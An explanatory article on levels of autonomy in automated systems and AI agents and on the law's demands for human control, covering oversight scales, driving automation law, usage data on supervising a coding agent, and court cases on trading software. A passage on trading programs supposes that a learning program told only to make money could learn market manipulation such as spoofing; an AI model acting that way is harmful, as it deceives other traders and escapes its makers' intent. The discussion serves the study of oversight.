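# Degrees of autonomy in automated systems and when the law requires human control

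## What it means for a system to act on its own

An automated system carries out a task, or part of one, without a person performing each step. Examples include thermostats, cruise control, spam filters, trading programs and software that calculates welfare benefits. AI agents are also automated systems. They are programs that use an AI model to plan and take actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. Automated systems differ in how much they do without a person, and what the law requires often depends on that difference. The law allows a machine to make some decisions alone, but requires a person to decide, approve, or at least be able to step in on others.

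A social network might use software to scan posts for scams. When the software finds a likely scam, it may simply show the post to a moderator, perhaps with a score and the account's history, and the moderator decides what to do. Alternatively, it may propose suspending the account, which the moderator approves or refuses with a click. The moderator does much less work in the second case, but either way the account stays open until a person acts. Both arrangements have a "human in the loop", meaning that the machine's action takes effect only after a person decides or approves.

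The network could instead let the software suspend accounts by itself while a moderator, called a "human on the loop", watches the list of suspensions and can halt or reverse them. If no one approves or watches the suspensions, the human is "out of the loop".

A machine's autonomy is the degree to which it selects and carries out actions without a person's input at the time. It increases across the four versions of the suspension. Human review after the action does not reduce autonomy. A user who appeals and reaches a person the following week has a remedy, possibly a good one, but the suspension still took effect without human input.

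The terms vary slightly between sources. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2019) writes "over the loop" where most people write "on the loop". The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* calls an agent autonomous if it acts without human intervention and semi-autonomous if there is a human in the loop.

Online platforms in the European Union already have to sort their decisions in roughly this way. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires a platform that restricts a user's content to give that user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement covers the type of restriction, the grounds for it and the facts behind it. The platform also files a copy in a public database. Under the Commission's *API and Schema* for those filings, the platform records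 whether it has suspended or terminated an account, and marks the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The "partially automated" label is coarse, because it could cover both a moderator who weighs every case and one who approves every case without weighing it.

The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* has shown about 3.8 billion statements of reasons for a six-month period, with 43% of decisions fully automated. That percentage covers restrictions of every kind. According to *DSA statements of reasons*, an analysis on a personal website, Google Shopping files the large majority of the statements, almost all about product listings outside the marketplace's scope. So 43% is a poor guide to how often platforms suspend accounts without human review.

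Platforms also record how a post was detected separately from how the decision about it was made. A machine may find a post that a person then decides on, or it may decide on a post that a person reported. Whether a human is in the loop therefore has to be specified for each step, and calling a whole system "autonomous" leaves unclear which step is meant.

Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, based partly on nationality, and officers gave the riskier groups closer scrutiny. When two civil society organisations brought a legal challenge, the Home Office answered that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. An officer was involved in each visa decision, but the tool had already influenced how closely the officer examined the application. Palmiotto (2024) opens *When Is a Decision Automated?* with this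 case and argues that automated systems in public administration mostly assist officials, and that they can violate people's rights even in that role.

People also do not always supervise a system as planned. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel as a human on the loop, to intervene if necessary. Chesterman recounts that the police concluded she had most likely been watching a streamed television show for the previous twenty minutes, and that Uber had not designed the system to alert her.

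The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people overseeing a system can come to accept its outputs mainly because a machine produced them. The process is then in effect automated, even if a person signs off at the end.

### Two questions inside one word

Everything above concerns how much a person does while the system is operating. People also use "autonomy" when discussing how far a system's behaviour follows from what its makers wrote.

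Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, finds that AI researchers call a system autonomous when it operates without human control, and sometimes when it can learn from experience and act on what it has learned. Neither use has much to do with autonomy in people, which Prunkl takes to mean acting on one's own beliefs, values and reasons.

Chesterman's article uses "autonomous" in both senses. He writes that a program applying rules that people wrote would not normally count as truly autonomous, and that he is interested in tools whose conclusions nobody can attribute directly to a human author. By his conclusion, he is using a plainer definition, in which an autonomous system is one that takes decisions "without further input from a human". The rule-following program meets that definition if it runs by itself.

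Giving the two meanings separate names makes it easier to think clearly. "Autonomy" can keep the first, and the second can be called "independence from the makers", the degree to which a system's behaviour cannot be traced to, or foreseen from, what its designers wrote.

Suppose a social network's software suspends any account that sends the same link to more than 500 strangers within an hour. A programmer wrote that rule, and anyone who reads it can predict what the software will do. The software has high autonomy because it can run unattended, but very little independence from its makers. Now suppose the network trains a model on a million past suspensions to pick out suspicious accounts. Nobody wrote down what the model looks for, and the staff may be unable to explain why it picked one account and not another. The network can still keep the model's autonomy low by requiring a moderator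 to approve every suspension.

Familiar systems fill all four combinations:

| | A person approves each action | Nobody approves or watches |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the rules** | A clerk signs off a benefit payment that a formula has calculated | A thermostat switches the heating on |
| **The system learned from data** | A radiologist accepts or rejects a model's reading of a mammogram | A spam filter moves an email out of the inbox |

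*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses the thermostat to show that even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. The paper also distinguishes what a machine can do by itself from what people allow it to do by itself. NASA's early Mars rovers could have done more on their own than they did, but a mistake would have been very expensive, so NASA had a large team of engineers direct them closely. How autonomously a machine acts therefore depends partly on what the people in charge choose to allow, and cannot be determined from its capabilities alone.

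A system that follows fixed rules can still produce wrong results. Australia's "Robo-debt" programme, launched in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, applied its rules systematically, and anyone with access to them could have foreseen how it would behave. But the rules left out parts of the complicated law they were supposed to reproduce, and by Chesterman's account around one in five recipients got a debt notice in error.

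EU law largely separates autonomy from adaptiveness. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) relate autonomy to human involvement and separately treat adaptiveness as a change in a system's behaviour through self-learning while in use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

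Adaptiveness is narrower than independence from makers, because a model can finish its training before release, never change again, and still behave in ways nobody programmed. The part of the definition about inference comes closer to describing that independence, since it excludes software that only executes rules defined by people. The boundary is still slightly blurred, because the European Commission counts some expert systems as AI, such as early medical diagnosis programs that reasoned from knowledge doctors had encoded by hand.

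The Commission also requires little autonomy for software to count as an "AI system". A system has some autonomy if it produces a recommendation by itself, even from input that a person typed in. Software can therefore meet the legal definition even if a person makes every final decision.

The distinction matters in practice because different laws apply different tests. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The test is whether a person took a real part in the decision, however simple the software. The EDPS accordingly includes systems with predefined rules and no AI in its account of automated decision-making. Under the AI Act, the threshold test is whether the software infers anything. The network's 500-link rule, running unattended, could therefore fall under Article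 22 but outside the AI Act. If a moderator properly considers each suspension, the trained model could be an AI system under the Act without the suspensions falling under Article 22.

### Who is involved, and when a decision matters in law

When somebody disputes what an automated system did, a court or regulator needs a person or organisation to address. There are usually four parties who might be involved. The provider develops the system and places it on the market. The deployer uses it in its own work. An individual operator, such as the moderator, supervises it or acts on its output. The fourth is the person affected, here the account holder. If the social network buys its moderation software from a specialist firm, the firm is the provider and the network is the deployer. A network that writes its own software may be responsible as both provider and deployer.

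An automated system can affect people who are neither its customers nor its users. Elaine Herzberg was crossing a road when an automated Uber car hit and killed her. Chesterman lists who might bear responsibility for her death: Uber, the "driver", the company that made the AI system, the car itself, or no one. Bradshaw and colleagues say that only people are held responsible for consequences, which would exclude the car. About a year after the crash, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal liability for Uber and recommended further investigation of Vasquez, the car's operator. At that point Vasquez still faced possible prosecution, despite presumably having the least say in how the system worked.

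A decision becomes legally relevant when it changes someone's rights, duties, status or liability. Refusing a benefit claim affects a right to payment, a debt notice asserts a duty to pay, and a visa decision settles a person's status in a country. A driving system that brakes too late can leave somebody liable for an injury, even though people wouldn't ordinarily call braking a legal decision. Most of what automated systems do, such as turning on a boiler or picking the next song, has no such effect and raises no legal question.

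European data protection authorities use a similar test. Palmiotto reports that their guidelines on the GDPR treat a decision as having legal effects when it affects someone's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. The contractual part brings in many private decisions. For example, a shopkeeper who sells through a business account has an agreement with the platform, and a suspension can cut off both the service and the payments. The GDPR also covers decisions with similarly significant non-legal effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is one of the regulation's own examples.

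A decision's effect on the person subject to it does not depend on how much a human was involved. A shopkeeper whose account is closed loses the same sales whether a moderator spent an hour on the case or software closed the account overnight. People disagree about whether the law should still treat the two cases differently, and the reasons for doing so vary by field.

Chesterman distinguishes three problems that autonomous systems raise. The first is the practical problem of managing risk, which includes keeping a new technology safe and deciding who pays when it causes harm. His main example is the driverless car. The second is the moral question of whether people may leave certain acts, such as the choice to kill in war, to a machine at all. The third is whether public authorities can legitimately let an algorithm make decisions about the rights and obligations of individuals.

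## Scales that grade how much a person still does

The categories "in," "on" and "out of the loop" are too coarse to show how much a person still does. A moderator who chooses among twenty possible actions and one who clicks "approve" on a single proposal are both in the loop. Engineers have built finer scales, and the best-known early one comes from research on underwater robots.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over parts of that work. With a system under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could record the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, then press a button to have the arm do the job. The arm measured resistance to detect whether the nut was still on, and kept turning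 if it was. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick.

Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes that arrangement well. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended them to. There are ten levels, which people usually cite in a shortened wording from 2000. In paraphrase:

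1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
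10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Levels 1 to 5 keep the human in the loop. The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, and it matters most when the person does nothing, because the action then goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. From level 7 upwards, the person has no say before the action, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out afterwards. Someone at level 7 may still be on the loop if the machine takes many small actions in a row, because a report on one action gives them a chance to stop the next.

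A single grade works best for a system that performs only one function. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four functions, each graded from low to high: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Separate grades help describe systems like the UK Home Office's visa tool, which automated part of the analysis while officers made every decision. A scale that graded only decisions would put the tool near the bottom.

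The four grades also make clear that a machine can do more without a person controlling less, which a single scale can obscure. When software finds every document relevant to a benefit claim, for example, the caseworker who reads those documents may control the outcome better than before. Parasuraman and his co-authors offered design guidance, which the 1978 levels lacked. They advised designers to consider first how a given level affects the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how harmful a wrong action would be.

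### Roles for the user of an AI agent

AI agents need their own scale because the same agent can run under very different degrees of supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user. Its example is a single hypothetical agent, with a fixed model and tools, that is asked to help the user find out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

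At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads and consults the user about direction. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over.

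At level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent interrupts only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an *observer* who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

Feng and his co-authors argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can safely run alone on a simple, well-defined task. NASA's closely directed Mars rovers are an older example of capable machines with low autonomy. If the argument is right, developers cannot use their models' growing capability to excuse a lack of supervision, because they chose how much supervision to build in.

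Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy fits this argument less well. They would first run an agent on a set of tasks without help, and grade it at level 5 if it reached a chosen success rate. Otherwise, a user would gradually give it more help until it succeeded, and the help it needed would determine its grade. But the help an agent needs depends heavily on its capability, so a weak agent could get a low grade even if its developer has set it to run unsupervised.

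"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who added a new tool would have to renew it. The paper acknowledges that the level alone can be a misleading guide to risk. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another can do so only after a user clicks "approve". The first is at level 5 and the second at level 4, but the risks are similar if the user approves readily.

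A level of autonomy also leaves open what the agent is able to do. An agent with nothing but a calculator can run all night unsupervised and harm nobody. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore keep five levels of autonomy, adapted from the user roles, and add five levels for the reach of an agent's tools, which they call "agency":

| Reach | What the agent can do | Example |
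|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only on the text it receives | Summarise a document |
| 2 | Use safe local tools | Flag missing fields in a draft form |
| 3 | Read outside sources but change nothing | Search a case-law database |
| 4 | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo | Create a pending case note |
| 5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo | Submit a final filing or make a payment |

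In this scheme, whether people can undo an action depends on the action and how hard it is to reverse, not on who approved it. A payment therefore stays at level 5 even if a person signs off on it.

An agent can have a long reach but little autonomy, or the reverse. Safin and Balta describe an agent that updates records or sends formal notices while an official orders each step. Another agent continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, almost without human involvement, but it cannot alter any official record. Safin and Balta argue that designers should usually give an agent less reach as its autonomy increases, because people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent's errors. They sketch curves of equally workable combinations but say the curves don't represent a formal relationship. The trade-off is therefore a design argument, and nobody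 has measured it.

Their top level of autonomy also differs from the one they adapted. Their human observer "monitors and can intervene", whereas the observer in the original has only an off-switch. Anyone who calls an agent "level 5" therefore needs to name the scale they are using.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reject the idea of a spectrum and argue that chatbots and agents differ in kind. A chatbot produces text and stops. A developer turns it into an agent by putting the model inside a loop, in which a program reads the model's text as a command, runs the command on an outside system, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. Osmond and Jego object that phrases such as the EU AI Act's "varying levels of autonomy" place a chatbot and an agent with access to a live database on the same scale, separated only by how much a person is present. They also warn that a rule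 covering only levels 4 and 5 would exclude less autonomous agents, even though those agents already have the loop and the tools.

That warning is a good reason not to use a level of autonomy as the only test in a rule, but it doesn't show that levels are a mistake. Osmond and Jego themselves describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the command being executed. The loop makes it possible for an agent to act unsupervised, but a developer can require confirmation for every command, some or none, and a scale can grade that choice.

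Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat autonomy as one of five dimensions on which agents vary, along with interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. They also cite research in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, so users may not understand the role a designer has assigned them.

### How much autonomy users grant in practice

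*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which the AI company Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, reports data on what users do. The data cover Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, and the commands that Claude models issued in other companies' products.

One measure was the length of a "turn", the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause and that users were allowing less autonomy than the models could handle. This supports the claim that autonomy and capability are separate, although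 turn length is a rough measure, because a faster model finishes sooner and users may have begun to set longer tasks.

People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

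The interruption figures support that reading only in part. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), which suggests that they were watching. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data cannot show whether they were watching those turns. Approving each step does not guarantee attention either, since users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic.

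Users who approve everything in advance but still interrupt the agent don't fit neatly into any of the five roles. They aren't approvers, because the agent no longer asks for their approval, and they aren't pure observers, because they can redirect its work.

Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. In a sample of nearly a million commands from other companies' products, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the commands, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the results later. Nearly half the commands concerned software engineering, so the percentages are weak evidence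 about agents in banks or public offices.

All these figures describe the winter of 2025–26, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. In August 2026, Anthropic began using automated checks by default instead of most of those prompts on several subscription plans, so a session without manual approval no longer means the user chose to go without it.

### One trading program on three scales

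Suppose a fund manager tells a program to buy 200,000 shares in a company before the market closes. The program reads prices, predicts how much other people will trade, and splits the purchase into several hundred orders, choosing the time and price of each. It sends orders worth £50,000 or less without approval and waits for a trader to approve larger ones. The trader sees every completed trade on a screen and can halt the program.

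| Scale | Grade |
|---|---|
| Ten levels (1978) | 7 for small orders, 5 for large ones |
| Four functions (2000) | Gathering and analysing: high. Deciding: medium, because the manager chose the company and the amount. Acting: high for small orders, lower for large ones |
| User roles (2025) | 4 out of 5, with the trader as approver |

The user-role scale puts the program near the top, while the 1978 scale puts its large orders in the middle, though both grades describe the same click on "approve". The 1978 scale has five levels above approval, most of them about what the computer tells the person, while the user-role scale has only one.

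A change to the system can also affect its grade on one scale but not the other. If the firm changed the screen to show completed trades only on request, small orders would move from 7 to 8 on the 1978 scale, while the user-role grade would stay the same. If the firm dropped the approval step, the trader would go from approver to something close to observer, but the 1978 grade for small orders would not change.

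Letting the program choose which company to buy would be a much bigger change, and the "deciding" grade would rise sharply. The user-role grade could stay at 4, because the trader would still approve large orders. On the 1978 scale, each small order would still be a 7, and the change would show up only if somebody graded the choice of company as a separate decision. The program would score a 5 throughout on Safin and Balta's scale of reach, since undoing a trade means trading again at whatever price the market then offers.

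A grade is therefore of little use to a regulator, or to anyone else, without a statement of which decision it applies to.

### Driving, where the levels entered the law

Car makers and regulators grade driving systems on a six-level scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers, defines the levels, and a one-page chart, SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), puts them in terms of what the person in the driver's seat has to do:

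| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drive, supervising constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Drive, supervising constantly |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Nothing while the system is on |
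| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing while the system is on |

The levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, so the same car can be at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the same scale in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). That edition was still current in July 2026, although ISO has marked it for revision.

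The most important change for responsibility comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, according to the chart, the person is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". They are on the loop the whole time and must watch the road and notice for themselves when something is wrong. At level 3 the system drives and detects problems. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the person's role as being "available to take over upon request". They are out of the loop until the request comes, and then have to respond, making sense of the traffic within seconds.

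Drivers can easily miss this because a level 2 car and a level 3 car may feel identical from the driver's seat. In *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, PAVE, a group that educates the public about self-driving cars, attributes much of the confusion to the levels being defined from an engineering viewpoint. It recommends separate categories for public discussion, based on how people use the vehicles.

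The SAE levels also describe the role the designers gave the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature that adjusts the car's speed. That person still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

The 2018 crash in Tempe shows how far a person's behaviour can depart from their assigned role. Uber was developing a car that would eventually need no driver, but during tests Rafaela Vasquez had to supervise it constantly, much as a level 2 driver must. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system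 was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its operators, including its failure to deal with the complacency that automation can produce. Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charge. Prosecutors held Vasquez responsible for the role Uber had given her as the person on the loop, although the Board had found that Uber did too little to make sure anyone could perform it.

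International road law long assumed that every vehicle would have a human driver. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which binds most European countries but not the United States, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepted driving systems that meet UN technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. A further amendment, Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats the driver requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. This exception applies only within the country whose rules the system meets, so a car that may lawfully drive itself in one country may need a human driver after crossing the border.

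The UN's technical rules for vehicles, which the EU, the UK and Japan apply, treat level 2 and level 3 differently. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems, which help a driver who remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and warn them if not, which Uber's test car did not do.

Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at up to 60 km/h and since 2023 at up to 130 km/h. The system must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. When the driver must take over, the system issues a "transition demand", and if the driver does not respond, it must stop the car, normally after waiting at least ten seconds. The car also records when the system was active, so investigators can tell whether the person or the system was driving. UN regulators scheduled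 a broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in assigning responsibility, without using the SAE numbers. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This roughly matches SAE's boundary between levels 2 and 3.

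Once the government has authorised a vehicle as self-driving, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how it drives. This is usually the manufacturer or the software developer. The person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving while the system is in control. They remain responsible for things like insurance and the condition of the car. They must also take over if the car issues a transition demand, and they lose their immunity when the time allowed for taking over runs out. A safety driver in a test car like Uber's would not be immune, because the immunity covers only authorised vehicles, which must be able to drive safely without anyone monitoring them.

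For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The government aims to put the whole scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, and in 2025 it announced that pilots of driverless taxi and bus services could start from spring 2026.

SAE's chart gives a local driverless taxi as its example of level 4. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a fully driverless taxi service had newly opened on the Las Vegas Strip by the start of December 2026 and that driverless taxi fleets were growing on three continents. Everyone inside is a passenger, so the police have no driver to fine if the car breaks a traffic rule.

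## How far a system departs from what its makers wrote, and whose act it is

Levels of autonomy don't measure how far a system's behaviour follows from what its makers wrote. That tends to matter once something has gone wrong, when a customer or a court may want to know what the makers could have foreseen, what their tests would have revealed, and whether anyone can explain the result.

### Four kinds of system

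Suppose a currency dealer uses software to quote the prices at which it sells euros. In the simplest version, a programmer writes a fixed rule that takes the best price other sellers are offering and adds 1%. The quote is predictable, and a tester can run every branch of the program. If a customer complains, the dealer can point to the line that produced the price. Foreseeing every situation the rule will meet is harder. The programmer has to decide what happens if no other seller is offering anything, and may pick a number without much thought because that situation seems so unlikely.

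Alternatively, the dealer could train a model on ten years of trades and then leave it unchanged. The makers choose the data and what counts as a good quote, but nobody writes the model's responses. Chesterman gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of the board game Go and developed strategies that no human player could beat. The dealer can measure how often the model errs on trades held back from training, and the model doesn't change after testing. But the test results are a poor guide to markets unlike those in the data. To explain a quote, the dealer can change the inputs one at a time and see which ones move the price, but this shows a pattern in the model's behaviour rather than a reason that any person had for it.

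If the model keeps learning from each day's trades, a test describes only the version the dealer tested. Explaining last month's quote requires a saved copy of last month's model. Outsiders can also influence what the system does, because it learns partly from their behaviour. In a talk on automated traders, the computer scientist Michael Wellman (2016) showed that a manipulator could move the market price by exploiting traders that used a simple learning strategy.

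Finally, the dealer could tell an AI agent to sell a million euros by Friday at a good price, and let it choose which buyers to contact and what to offer them. The underlying model may stay the same, but the agent takes a new route to the goal each time. Osmond and Jego argue that the original developer cannot foresee the steps it will take. In their view, this undermines both the EU AI Act's reliance on a system's "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and ordinary testing, which compares an output with a known right answer.

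Osmond and Jego go too far when they call all of an agent's intermediate actions unforeseeable. As they note, an agent can act only through the tools its developer gives it, so the developer can foresee at least the outer limits of those actions. An agent's log of commands can also make its actions fairly easy to reconstruct, even if nobody can explain why the model chose them.

Often no single maker sees the whole system. Osmond and Jego describe a business that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The company that trained the model didn't know about the database. The AI Act treats that company as the provider and the business as the deployer, but the system's behaviour results from what both of them did.

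### Trading programs that take more initiative

A program's independence from its makers is most worrying when the program can reach its goal by means they would have ruled out. Wellman's talk describes levels of this independence for programs that look for arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheaper and selling it where it costs more. At the lowest level, the program passively searches for existing price gaps. At the next, it deliberately moves the market to widen them. At the third, it tries to create new opportunities, and might, for instance, plant a false report of a takeover.

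Wellman's example of the middle level is spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. A slide based on data from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority shows an example. A trader bought 17 lots at 115.86 while sell orders, apparently the trader's own, made the market look weak. The sell orders disappeared after the purchase. The trader then used buy orders as the decoy and sold 17 lots at 115.88.

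People can write programs for any of these levels by hand, so a spoofing program isn't necessarily independent of its makers. The harder case is a learning program instructed only to make money, which might learn to spoof because it is profitable. The Future of Life Institute, in a profile of Wellman, warns that trading systems may learn to make money in dangerous ways their programmers never intended. Wellman's 2016 slides listed the automatic learning of manipulation strategies as an open research question.

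US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. If a program developed the tactic by itself, prosecutors may struggle to find a person who had that intent. A court in Singapore faced a similar problem in a contract case when it had to decide what a company "knew" about trades its software made overnight.

### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine also did about 98% of the market-making there, continually offering to buy and sell so that other users could trade. Its program placed orders using prices from other exchanges.

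B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen wanted it to keep running if there were too few orders, so he added an artificial fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

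On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. The existing orders dwindled over the next six days. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate.

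Nobody at either company knew about the trades as they happened. Quoine's terms said that a filled order was irreversible, but the company cancelled the trades after discovering them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defence was that the customers had made a mistake. This defence depended on what B2C2 knew, because under Singapore law a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a term and the other actually knows of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake, but only if that party behaved unconscionably.

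Quoine suggested imagining that the traders had met face to face on 19 April. The trial judge rejected this as artificial in 2019, because the traders had chosen to trade through computers so that no one would be involved. He compared B2C2's software with a kitchen blender. The person who fills a blender and switches it on knows what it is doing as it runs. With trading software, he said, the relevant knowledge is that of the programmer, who made it work as it did.

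The Court of Appeal agreed by four to one. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. B2C2's software could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the judges traced the price of 10 bitcoin back to him. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept that price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

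The court also considered anything the programmer or the person running the software learned before the trades took place. Otherwise, a trader could discover a fault, leave the program running to profit from it, and plead ignorance because the code was written before the discovery.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had reduced the fallback price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge found that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. The Court of Appeal added that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

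The majority also had a simpler reason to reject the defence that the contracts were void. Both programs had arrived at the price as designed, so the customers weren't mistaken about a term of the contract, but about whether the exchange would work properly. The majority said this might be enough to defeat the defence, and examined Boonen's knowledge on the assumption that there had been a relevant mistake. Later courts therefore have some room to treat the programmer test as a secondary ground.

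B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had risen sharply since the trades, and had left the amount of damages to be decided later.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have made of the trades. He took the answer from B2C2's own reaction, an email Boonen sent Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email showed only what Boonen believed after the trades, and that someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reported one. Mance replied that a trader who at once recognises a windfall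 as an error should not be allowed to keep it.

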